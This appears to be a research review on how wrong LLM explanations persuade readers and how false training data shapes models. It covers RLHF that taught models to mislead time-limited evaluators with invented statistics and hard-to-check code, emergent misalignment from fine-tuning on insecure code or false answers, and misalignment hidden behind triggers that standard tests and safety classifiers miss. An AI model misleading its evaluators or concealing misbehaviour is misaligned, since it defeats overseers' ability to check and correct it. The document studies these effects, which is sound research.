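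When the system called a false headline true, the verdict alone raised belief by 0.71 points, and the explanation added another 0.32. When it called a true headline false, the verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points, and the explanation lowered it by another 0.72. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not clearly harder to mislead. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were swayed more by the explanation.

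Readers believed false headlines about 0.35 points less when the explanation gave reasons that would not have established the verdict even if they were true, so readers were not responding to fluency alone. For true headlines, the difference was not statistically significant.

These results probably overstate the effect of ordinary errors, because Danry and colleagues told GPT-3 to argue for the wrong verdict and kept its better attempts. The trivia items also seem less reliable than the headlines. One published example lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true, with an "honest" explanation about matte black paint, although flight recorders are bright orange.

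Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested mistakes that ChatGPT made without being told to. They asked 80 people to judge claims that others had written to be hard to check. People were right 59 percent of the time without help and 74 percent of the time with ChatGPT's explanations, which gave the right verdict for 78 percent of the claims. But when the explanation was wrong, their accuracy was only 35 percent, compared with 49 percent for people who judged the same claims unaided. The unaided group saw neither an explanation nor a verdict, so the wrong verdict alone may account for part of the difference.

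Two later studies made the stricter comparison with newer models. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, showed 308 people GPT-4o's answers to difficult yes-or-no questions. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed groups of 25 people DeepSeek-R1's answers to science and mathematics problems from an Indian entrance exam. In each study, half the answers were wrong.

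| What readers saw | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| **Kim and colleagues** | | |
| Answer only | 78.2% | 67.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 82.8% | 78.2% |
| Answer and links to sources | 68.2% | 73.4% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 76.9% | 79.9% |
| **Palod and colleagues** | | |
| Answer only | 54.2% | 60.4% |
| Answer and argument in its favour | 58.0% | 74.0% |
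| Answer and full reasoning trace | 54.0% | 75.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 46.9% | 67.7% |

In both studies, an argument in favour of the answer raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four or five points and of right answers by 11 to 14 points, so it helped readers somewhat. Palod and colleagues call reasoning traces and one-sided explanations "persuasive but not informative", but their own figures for traces don't support this, because readers who saw a trace accepted far more right answers and no more wrong ones.

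The harm in these two studies is also small enough that chance could explain part of it. Each of Palod's groups judged about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of four percentage points is about four judgements. In Kim's larger study, the difference is about 14 judgements in 308.

Readers' ratings are more worrying. Kim and colleagues asked readers to rate how well each response justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. Explanations of right answers scored 5.52 on average, and explanations of wrong answers scored 5.51. Explanations also reduced the share of readers who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer, from 65 percent to 28 percent.

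Giving an explanation at all seems to sway people more than wording it forcefully. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted whether students would pass a class or whether adults earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, either alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. People followed the prediction significantly more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it appeared alone, and persuasive wording brought no further increase. They followed both right and wrong predictions more often, so their accuracy did not improve.

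Current models can be very persuasive when someone instructs them to mislead. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model told to argue for or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, and the truth had no consistent advantage, though later corrections reversed the increase. Because the models were told to persuade, the study does not show how convincing their unintended errors are.

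### Explanations that expose an error

Unlike a bare answer, an explanation gives readers something to check. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, using reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Participants saw ChatGPT-5's answers to ten questions, six of them right and four wrong. Those who saw only the answers replaced a wrong answer with the right one 27.5 percent of the time, compared with 47.5 percent for those who also saw the model's explanations.

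They also accepted more of the right answers (89.2 percent, compared with 62.5 percent). Their overall accuracy was 72.5 percent, compared with 48.5 percent for people without explanations and 60 percent for the model itself. Explanations written by human experts helped less, and people who saw them were 55.5 percent accurate. Each group had only 20 people, and even the best group corrected fewer than half of the model's errors.

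The benefit did not carry over to puzzles about completing a pattern of shapes. In one experiment, 27 people solved 37.0 percent of these puzzles on their own and 49.8 percent after seeing a model's answer. After they also saw an explanation, in words or as a heat map, they solved 48.8 percent, but their confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the best form of help depends on the task. A likely reason for the difference is that an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check a verbal argument, whereas a description of shapes is hard to compare with the picture.

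Readers can also find contradictions without outside knowledge. In the study by Si and colleagues, the most common reason for rejecting a wrong explanation was that it contradicted itself. One claim was that Charles Evans Hughes, an American judge, died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called the claim false and then confirmed both parts. In Kim's study, GPT-4o wrote in one explanation that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

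The double-counting solution has no such contradiction, so a reader can catch the error only by listing the programmes or seeing an argument for a different answer.

Showing readers arguments on both sides helps them catch errors, but it can reduce their accuracy when the model is right. When Si and colleagues had ChatGPT argue both for and against each claim, readers' accuracy rose from 35 to 56 percent on claims where its single explanation had been wrong. Accuracy fell from 87 to 73 percent where that explanation had been right, because readers had to choose between two plausible arguments. In Palod's study, readers were least likely to accept wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides, and they still accepted more right answers than they did with no explanation.

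Original sources are another safeguard. People in Si's study who read Wikipedia passages instead of ChatGPT's explanations were about as accurate overall (73 percent) and did much better on the claims that ChatGPT got wrong (54 percent). But they took two and a half times as long. In Kim's study, links to sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers by ten points when there was no explanation, but adding an explanation undid most of this benefit.

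### Training on human approval

These experiments changed what readers saw, not the models. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) instead compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people are likely to rate highly.

In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Human evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and they could consult the passage. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to judge it and could write and run their own tests. The team recruited 35 experienced readers for the first task and 10 students who knew Python for the second, and paid them more for correct judgements.

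The starting models had 7 billion parameters and had learned only by imitation, through pretraining and then fine-tuning on example answers. For the reading task, the team tried two rewards, one based on human ratings of similar arguments and one based on general preferences between chatbot answers. They didn't have enough human ratings of programs, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest available tests. In a pilot study, evaluators had usually written only two or three simple tests.

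| Task and reward | Change in overall approval | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training barely changed the models' real accuracy. Evaluators approved more outputs afterward mainly because they approved more wrong ones. They used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model than on those from the original, so they had not become careless.

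After approval training, errors in the arguments and programs were harder to find. Before the training, the reading model's invented evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and the model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. Afterwards, it invented statistics that seemed authoritative and argued consistently for the wrong choice. The programming model wrote more tangled code, which pushed evaluators to rely on tests instead of reading it. One evaluator was completely sure that a wrong program was correct. It passed all four tests the evaluator wrote, but only 26.8 percent of the full set.

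As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the same starting models with a reward for being right, using the answer key for the reading task and all the tests for programs. Accuracy improved, and approval of wrong outputs rose much less than it had under the approval-based rewards. These results support the conclusion that the problem was the approval-based reward, which taught the models to satisfy a judge who could not check everything, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

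This is good evidence that training on approval can produce persuasive errors, but it comes from small, old models, and the programming reward only simulated human judgement. The evaluators also had limited time, and might have caught many of the errors if given an hour.

### What imitation may contribute

Evidence about approval training cannot show that mistaken web text makes models persuasive. The models in Wen's experiment had the same pretraining before and after RLHF, so a difference in pretraining data cannot explain the increase.

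Evaluators had already approved 30 to 47 percent of wrong outputs from the starting models, which had learned only by imitation. These rates don't establish that imitation alone produces persuasive errors, because a hurried evaluator choosing between two answers would approve many wrong ones just by guessing. The study also didn't compare these rates with those for models that had imitated clumsier text, or for wrong answers shown without an argument.

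In the TruthfulQA paper, the most truthful GPT-3 model still gave answers that were both false and informative to 42 percent of the questions, compared with 6 percent for people. Lin and colleagues expected such answers to be more likely to deceive because they often mimic popular misconceptions, but did not test this on readers.

There is still good reason to expect models to become convincing when they are wrong. Misconceptions become popular by convincing people, and forum users may also vote for explanations that sound right. A model that imitates popular mistakes would therefore be imitating arguments that have already persuaded people. To test this, researchers could train identical models on equally wrong explanations, giving some models persuasive ones and others clumsy ones, and compare how often readers accept the models' errors. None of the experiments with readers described here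 varied the training text in this way.

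## Can false explanations change how a model behaves on other subjects?

Fine-tuning a model on false answers can make it behave badly on subjects the answers don't cover, even when the answers are harmless. The effect seems strongest when the model can already distinguish the answers from correct ones, so plausible mistakes should cause less of it. Nearly all the evidence comes from fine-tuning.

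### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not warn them about it. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. This spread of harmful behaviour from narrow training data to unrelated subjects is called *emergent misalignment*.

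*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two controls from the same study. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspected that the harm depends on whether the answers imply bad intentions.

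Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect with data that seem harmless. They developed *persona vectors*, directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) reports their finding that fine-tuning on invalid solutions to mathematics problems made models more inclined towards evil.

Domingues and colleagues later fine-tuned eight open models on one of Chen's mathematics datasets and asked them the eight questions most often used to detect emergent misalignment. The average rate of misaligned answers was zero. But when prompts pressured the models to deny a fact, deception rose by 31 percent of the maximum possible increase. For example, a model that had deceived 50 percent of the time would do so about 65 percent of the time. Models trained on insecure code also scored zero on the eight questions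 in this study, so the training may have been too light to reproduce the original effect.

### Five levels of wrongness

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested whether the effect depends on how wrong the answers are. They had a model write wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. The model then rewrote each answer three times, making it worse each time. GPT-4.1-mini rated how wrong each version was, and the researchers sorted the versions into five levels.

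The table shows examples from a small Qwen model. In the math problem, the maximum reward is half of 240 and a program earns 90 percent of it, so the correct answer is 108. The trivia question is where to see the Eiffel Tower.

| Level | Mathematics | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Multiplies 120 by 0.90 but gives 110 | Madrid |
| 3 | Takes the maximum to be 360 and gets 324 | London |
| 5 | Takes the maximum to be 480, multiplies by 0.5 and gets 240 | Floating in the Gulf of Mexico |

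The team removed the instructions to answer wrongly and fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on each level separately. In mathematics, the model trained on the mildest level gave misaligned answers to 4 percent of unrelated questions, and the model trained on the most extreme level did so for more than 60 percent. The models lost little general ability.

The researchers also measured the model's "belief" in the answers, which here means only a preference for one statement over another. They asked a multiple-choice question that offered the true answer and a wrong answer from each level, rotating the order so that position would not matter. They also used a linear probe trained to tell true statements from false ones.

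Models became more misaligned when the original model had given answers like those in their training data a lower probability relative to the true answer. In each of the four subjects, the strength of the correlation was above 0.8 on questions from Betley's study and above 0.7 on a second set. After training, the models gave wrong answers to new questions in the subject but still favored the true answers when the questions were multiple-choice. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues propose that this inconsistency causes the misalignment.

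The correlation alone is weak evidence for this, because more extreme answers are both harder to believe and less like anything an honest assistant would write. Each subject also had only five levels.

### One false fact, presented in two ways

A second experiment kept the false claim the same and varied how the training data presented it. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues chose 12 facts that the original model clearly represented as true, such as the result of the 2016 Brexit referendum. For each, they had a model answer questions in three ways:

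- In the true version, the instructions described what really happened.
- In the "instructed-false" version, they told the model to answer incorrectly, based on a false claim such as that Remain had won, and never to admit that the claim was false.
- In the "immersive-false" version, they described a world in which the claim was true, along with its consequences, and told the model that it knew this to be so.

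The team again removed the instructions before fine-tuning, so the training data contained only questions and answers. They then used the probe to measure how much the trained model still favoured the truth:

$$\text{surviving belief} = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{true}} - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}{\sigma_{\text{control}}}$$

Here the two averages are the probe's average scores for true and false statements about the fact, and σ is the spread of its scores on unrelated text. A positive value means the model still represents the truth as more likely, even though it now states the falsehood.

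Among the instructed-false models, misalignment rose with surviving belief. The correlation was 0.96 on the questions from Betley's study and 0.77 on the second set. The coherent story misaligned the model less for all 12 facts on Betley's questions and for 11 on the second set, where the fact about mitochondria was a tie. The difference was large for Pluto but close to zero for several other facts. Most of the models trained on the story came to represent the false claim as more likely than the true one.

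Ordinary content filters did not detect the more harmful data. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged at most 2.2 percent of any false dataset, and GPT-4o, used as a harm judge, flagged at most 1.2 percent. Both flagged at least three-quarters of the examples in datasets of bad medical and financial advice. Persona vectors indicated that both versions were false but gave them similar scores on most traits. The exception was sycophancy, which scored higher in the instructed-false version for all seven facts the team checked. That difference may only reflect the instruction to assert the claim without qualification.

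The results support the idea that belief matters, but the two versions also differed in how their answers were produced. The model that wrote the answers was following an instruction to lie in one version and playing along with a story in the other, which may have left traces in the answers. Models trained on the story version were less misaligned even at the same level of surviving belief, so belief cannot be the whole explanation.

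A cleaner test would use false claims about events absent from the model's earlier training data. If misalignment comes from conflict with the model's existing beliefs, these claims should cause little of it. The team dropped eight such claims from its original 20 candidates and left the question to future work.

### What this predicts for plausible mistakes

If the harm comes from training a model to assert what it represents as false, then a mistake it doesn't represent as false should cause less misalignment, though it should leave the model more misinformed. A small model that can't detect the error in the double-counting method could learn to answer 12 to the course problem without contradicting anything it represents as true. A stronger model that already gets the correct answer, 9, would have to state something it represents as false. The same forum post might therefore teach the small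 model a bad method and make the stronger one slightly more dishonest, though nobody has tested this.

The low rate of misalignment from mildly wrong mathematics and the results with coherent stories both fit the prediction, but an earlier study by OpenAI does not. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law and mathematics. The subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment on average than the obviously wrong ones.

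Part of this difference may come from the scoring. Models trained on obviously wrong answers more often gave absurd or satirical replies, which the study counted as incoherent instead of misaligned. GPT-4o may also have recognised many of the subtle errors, since another copy of GPT-4o had written them on request. The study did not measure belief, so it does not refute the prediction, but it shows that making errors less obvious is not enough to prevent misalignment.

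The same study offers the closest evidence on mistakes that people actually make. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 5,039 low-quality human answers to mathematics questions, and on several other human datasets, both good and bad. Some of the resulting models gave many misaligned answers, but these models were also incoherent. The models that stayed coherent gave misaligned answers less than 1 percent of the time, whichever dataset the team used.

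Training on bad human data gave only slightly and inconsistently worse results than training on good human data. One of the answers counted as misaligned came from a model trained on harmless Python code, which suggested urinating on your own lawn every morning to assert dominance over a neighbour.

Wang and colleagues conclude that this is probably a different effect from emergent misalignment. The result is reassuring about honest human mistakes, but the models became incoherent after only five to ten training steps, so they may have seen too little of the data before then for a larger effect to develop.

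### Why wrong traces help in some studies and harm in others

Fine-tuning on traces with wrong answers often made models better at solving problems, which seems to conflict with these results. One difference is how wrong the training data were. Most wrong traces in the reasoning studies resembled the mildest level in *Knowingly Wrong*. The most extreme level is closer to Chandra and colleagues' traces with invented formulas, which also lowered accuracy.

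The errors were also produced differently. In most of the reasoning studies, a model tried to solve each problem and failed, whereas in the misalignment studies, a model usually followed an instruction to be wrong. If fine-tuning teaches a model what kind of author to imitate, the reasoning data suggests a fallible author, while the misalignment data suggests one who misleads people on purpose.

The studies also measured different things. The reasoning studies did not check how the models behaved on unrelated questions, so some of their improved models could have become slightly misaligned without anyone noticing. The models in *Knowingly Wrong* kept most of their general ability, so a good score on a standard benchmark does not rule out misalignment.

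### Other explanations

Wang and colleagues explain emergent misalignment through personas, an idea Joshi and colleagues also applied to truthfulness. Using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into simpler features, they found a feature that responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In this account, a model learns many personas in pretraining, and fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens the ones that make such answers more likely.

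This account is compatible with the results on belief, since a persona that knowingly states falsehoods is dishonest. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that traits such as dishonesty and overconfidence grew stronger as the training answers became more wrong. But the persona may not be consistent. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports that some fine-tuned models gave harmful answers while still identifying as aligned AI systems.

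Another explanation is that broad misbehaviour is easier to learn. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models can learn to misbehave only on the training task, but that misbehaving broadly is a more stable and efficient solution.

Too much training may also contribute. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the insecure-code result in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The effect appeared late in training. In five of the seven runs where it occurred, stopping earlier avoided it while keeping at least 90 percent of what the model had learned about the task.

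Smaller models can also become misaligned. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model gave misaligned answers 18 to 39 percent of the time after training on harmful text datasets, compared with 6 percent after training on insecure code.

### From fine-tuning to pretraining

No published experiment seems to have tested whether false explanations in pretraining cause misalignment on other subjects. A model has no beliefs at the start of pretraining, so a false explanation could contradict its beliefs only later, once it had learned enough to recognise the mistake. Even then, the model could attribute the mistake to the text's author without learning to make similar mistakes as an assistant.

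The closest pretraining evidence concerns text about AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models pretrained on different mixtures of such text. The mixture changed how often the models misbehaved before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets made all four misaligned. Good pretraining text did not protect the models from this fine-tuning. The study did not test false explanations.

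In a real corpus, mistakes are also mixed with a lot of sound text. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and wrong answers in fine-tuning, mild misalignment appeared once 25 percent of the health advice or 75 percent of the code was bad. Misalignment was also easy to reverse. Training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1 percent.

Mixing ordinary data into harmful training data can hide misalignment instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on data that were 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent ordinary chat. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when it was asked to format its answers as a Python string, 22.3 percent were misaligned.

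In another experiment, researchers trained a model on recipes that were poisonous if they contained fish and safe otherwise. The model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. If mistaken forum posts had a similar effect, it might appear only on questions that resemble those posts.

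## What happens when models' own explanations return as training data?

People post explanations that a model wrote, crawlers collect the pages, and developers train new models on them. The harm from this accidental reuse is probably modest as long as plenty of human text stays in the corpus. Developers also generate explanations on purpose, and those based on a reliable source can be better training material than ordinary web pages.

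Most of the experiments on recycling fine-tuned small models or trained tiny ones from scratch. The studies of deliberately generated text cover pretraining.

### How much of the web do models write?

In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) searched 51 Reddit communities for machine-written text from 2022 to 2024. They used Fast-DetectGPT, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model, because models tend to write more predictably than people. To avoid flagging human writers, they analysed only comments of at least 250 tokens, about 9 million of the 38 million they had collected. They counted a comment as machine-written only if the detector gave that a probability of at least 99 percent.

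Machines wrote little of Reddit by this strict standard. The highest monthly shares were 6.33 percent in r/askscience, where people answer science questions, 7.69 percent in a men's fashion community and 8.46 percent in r/teenagers. The share in r/politics never exceeded 1.28 percent. These peaks come from single months in single communities, so they don't represent typical levels.

Lowering the cutoff from 99 to 95 percent doubled the estimated share. In r/teenagers, the detector also flagged comments from before ChatGPT's release. La Cava and colleagues found these comments repetitive and badly punctuated. They suspect that early text generators produced them, but teenagers may have written them instead.

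*Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) reports much higher shares on some other sites. Between January 2022 and October 2024, the share of text that its detector attributed to AI rose from 1.77 to 37.03 percent on the blogging site Medium and from 2.06 to 38.95 percent on Quora. On Reddit it rose only from 1.31 to 2.45 percent. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so the detections from January 2022 are probably mostly false alarms. If the rate of false alarms stayed the same, they account for about half of the final Reddit figure but very little of the Quora one.

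Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared communities that give practical advice, such as r/legaladvice, with hobby communities. They used a detector to measure how much more machine-like the writing in each group became between 2021–22 and 2024–25. Comparing these changes cancels out any constant bias in the detector. The share of machine-written posts rose by two to three percentage points more in the advice communities. Comments, which contain the answers, showed no extra rise.

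This result does not mean that people wrote nearly all the comments, because an equal rise in both groups would have gone unnoticed. Fast-DetectGPT could also barely distinguish human comments from those written by three of the four models Ibrahim and Zaki tried. A second detector recognised comments from two of the four reasonably well. La Cava's team used longer comments, which are easier to classify, but probably still missed many that models wrote.

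Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT's answers five days after the model's release. *SOGPTSpotter* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a mistaken answer. A user asks how to undo a recent change in Git, a program that tracks versions of code, and ChatGPT explains in tidy numbered steps how to use "git delete commit", a command that does not exist. Moderators removed 47 posts that the team's detector had flagged, but nobody seems to have published an estimate of what share of the site's posts ChatGPT wrote.

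Indirect evidence of model-written answers comes from 170 other sites in the Stack Exchange network. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (Liu, 2026) tracked 56 words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "ensure", in 3.8 million answers. From the spring of 2023, their use was about 14 percent above its earlier trend. Compared with ordinary words of similar frequency, it rose about 29 percent on the third of sites where people edited answers least, and not at all on the third where they edited most. Answers that nobody had edited showed the same pattern, so editors removing the words cannot fully explain it. These figures cannot be converted into a share of machine-written answers, and some people may have picked up the words from reading model text.

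The newest estimate for the whole web is much higher than those for Reddit. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl. They estimate that 24 percent of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was 32.8 percent for pages written only in English, 29.5 percent on .com sites, and about 6 percent on .edu and .gov sites. Since January 2025 the overall share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year, mostly on sites that few others link to, such as those of small businesses.

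Some other counts cover only new writing. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) describes an analysis by the marketing agency Graphite, which found that the share of online articles that are mainly AI-generated has stayed near 50 percent for over a year. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) reports signs of AI authorship on about 10 percent of English-language pages collected in July 2026, but on 35 percent of those dated after ChatGPT's release. The overall share is lower because a crawl contains many older pages.

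Pew Research Center's 10 percent is still far below the 32.8 percent that Visokay and colleagues estimate, though both teams used the same main detector. Pew probably set a stricter cutoff, since it flagged only about 1 percent of .com pages from 2021.

All these studies count text of every kind, not only explanations, and whether a person or a model wrote a text is a poor guide to its accuracy. Dolezal and colleagues (2026) found no statistically significant evidence that more AI text makes the internet less accurate, according to the abstract quoted in *New Research* (DrWeb's Domain, 2026).

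### Why a low share is hard to measure

When machine-written text is rare, a detector's false alarms can outnumber its correct detections. Suppose machines wrote a share π of all texts, and a detector catches a fraction *s* of these but also flags a fraction *f* of human texts. The share it flags is

$$F = s\pi + f(1-\pi)$$

Visokay and colleagues' main detector caught 72 percent of machine-written English texts in one benchmark. They set its cutoff so that it would flag 1 percent of human texts, but on real English-only pages from before 2022 it flagged 4.5 percent, and on pages that mixed English with another language it flagged 28.5 percent. The table shows what a detector that catches 72 percent would report:

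| True machine-written share | Human texts flagged | Total flagged | Share of flagged texts by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 2.4% | 40% |
| 2% | 4.5% | 5.9% | 75% |
| 30% | 1% | 22.3% | 3% |
| 30% | 4.5% | 24.8% | 13% |

If 2 percent of the texts are machine-written, a few extra false alarms more than double the detector's estimate of that share. If 30 percent are machine-written, the estimate is too low, because the machine-written texts the detector misses outnumber the human-written texts it wrongly flags.

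Rearranging the formula corrects for both kinds of error:

$$\pi = \frac{F-f}{s-f}$$

But the correction needs accurate error rates. In the second row, a researcher who believed the detector flagged only 1 percent of human texts would calculate a share of 6.8 percent instead of 2 percent.

Visokay and colleagues therefore measured false alarms on pages crawled before 2022, when very little text was machine-written. To check this approach, they ran a commercial detector on 20,100 of those pages. It flagged only two, and neither was among the 1,593 that the main detector had flagged. This suggests that nearly all of the 1,593 were false alarms.

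Developers who want to remove machine-written text have the same problem. In the second row, deleting every flagged text would remove three human texts for each machine-written one. In *SynthSentry*, Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) instead score whole batches of documents, so that errors on single documents average out. But their simplest way of setting the threshold gave four times as many false alarms as intended, and they had to replace it.

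### How repeated copying loses knowledge

Models can lose knowledge by training on each other's text even if the text contains no errors. Suppose one statement in 10,000 mentions a certain fact, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 10,000 statements for its successor. The probability that none of them mentions the fact is

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.37$$

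If the successor trains only on these statements, it may never learn the fact, and then later models in the chain won't either. A fact ten times as common would have only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of disappearing.

*Model collapse* is the loss of rare content and of accuracy when models train repeatedly on model-written text. In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) used the setting from Shumailov and colleagues (2024), the usual reference on model collapse. Le fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small pretrained model, on Wikipedia text. The fine-tuned model then wrote a new training set of the same size, and Le fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on that set, repeating the cycle for ten generations.

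Le also trained a much simpler model, which predicts each word mainly from the two words before it, on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* for 12 generations. In both experiments, some versions mixed fresh human text into each new training set:

| Fresh human text in each generation | Simple model: rare words kept | OPT-125m: rare words kept | OPT-125m: final perplexity (47 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
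| None | 20% | 59% | 102 |
| 10% | 49% | 69% | 68 |
| 30% | 75% | 81% | 56 |
| 50% | 86% | 89% | 52 |

With fresh text, the losses levelled off. The simple model lost rare words almost exactly as fast as would be expected from random sampling. OPT-125m kept more of them, apparently because each generation restarted from pretrained weights that already encoded many rare words.

These experiments discard the old training data after each generation, but developers don't need to. According to Le, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that collapse does not occur if real data stay in the corpus as model-written text accumulates. When Le's simple model trained on every earlier corpus, it necessarily kept all its rare words because the original text was still there. Its perplexity still rose by about 30 percent, compared with more than sevenfold when it trained only on its latest output.

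Le also cites Dohmatob and colleagues (2025), who showed that even a small share of synthetic data can cause collapse. This may not contradict Gerstgrasser's result, because researchers define collapse in different ways. If a small but constant share of the text is flawed, a model's error could eventually stop falling as more of the same mixture is collected, yet not grow from one generation to the next.

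When collapse happens, it can be slow. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally proved in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) that forgetting takes a long time for some simple probability distributions when each generation has many samples. In *SIGMA* (2026), the output of a model that restarted from the same base in every generation narrowed mildly but steadily over 50 generations.

In theory, ignoring a model's own past output does not always avoid the problem. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) studies a game in which a generator receives examples from an unknown language and must eventually produce only new, valid ones. Some of the examples may be its own earlier outputs, including invalid ones. If the generator must succeed after a fixed number of distinct examples, whatever the language, this recycling does not change which problems are solvable.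 Under some weaker requirements, it makes certain solvable problems unsolvable. One difficulty is that a real example may match an earlier output, so the generator cannot determine whether such an example is valid.

### Fluent text with wrong facts

When models train on their own explanations, factual errors in fluent text are a bigger concern than the loss of rare words. Myakala and colleagues cite research on "knowledge collapse" in which models' output stayed grammatical and sounded confident long after its factual accuracy began to fall. They give no figures for this gap. In their own small fine-tuning test, machine-written text caused no loss of accuracy.

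Le measured factual accuracy with 2,000 invented people, each living in one of 50 cities. Le trained OPT-125m on sentences such as "X lives in Y", some of them fresh, true sentences and the rest written by the previous model. With only fresh sentences, the model named the right city for 55 percent of people. Accuracy in the later generations was 19 percent when 30 percent of the sentences were fresh, and 11 percent when 10 percent were fresh.

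These models restarted from OPT's original weights in each generation. A version that continued from its predecessor's weights, with 30 percent fresh sentences, reached 65 percent. It did better than the model trained only on fresh text because it could add new facts to those it had already learned.

That advantage shrank when people moved between cities. When 40 percent of the facts changed in each generation and 30 percent of the text was fresh, the restarted model gave an outdated city for 8 percent of people, and the model that kept its weights did so for 21 percent. Such answers are hard to spot because they were once correct. Le did not measure how fluent these models were, so the experiment does not show how long models keep writing fluently after their facts become inaccurate.

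Sumit and colleagues' model lost little accuracy over five rounds of self-training, though it became slightly overconfident. Training a model on its own output for a few rounds may therefore do little damage, especially to knowledge it learned in pretraining.

### A toy model of recycled errors

A simple calculation shows how errors could build up over many generations. This is a toy model with invented numbers. Suppose 10 percent of human explanations are wrong (*h* = 0.10). Each new model repeats errors at the rate at which they occur in its training text, and also gets 5 percent of the remaining explanations wrong (*g* = 0.05). If models write a share *a* of the next corpus and *e* is the current error rate, the next error rate is

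$$e' = (1-a)h + a\big(e + g(1-e)\big)$$

The error rate stops changing when *e*′ equals *e*, which gives

$$e^* = \frac{(1-a)h + ag}{1-a(1-g)}$$

Starting from a corpus written only by people, the results are:

| Share written by models | Error rate after five generations | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| 50% | 14.2% | 14.3% |
| 90% | 25.2% | 37.9% |

If models write 24 percent of the text, as Visokay and colleagues estimate for the web, the final error rate would be 11.4 percent. The harm is small until models write most of the text. With no human text, the error rate would climb towards 100 percent.

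Under the same assumptions, suppose people write nothing new and each generation of models adds a batch of text as large as the original human corpus. After ten generations, the error rate of the whole corpus would be 18.7 percent, compared with 46.1 percent if each batch replaced the previous one. Keeping the old text slows the growth of errors in this toy model but does not stop it, because every batch adds new ones.

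There is some experimental support for the form of the equation. It can be rewritten in terms of correct explanations:

$$1-e' = (1-a)(1-h) + a(1-g)(1-e)$$

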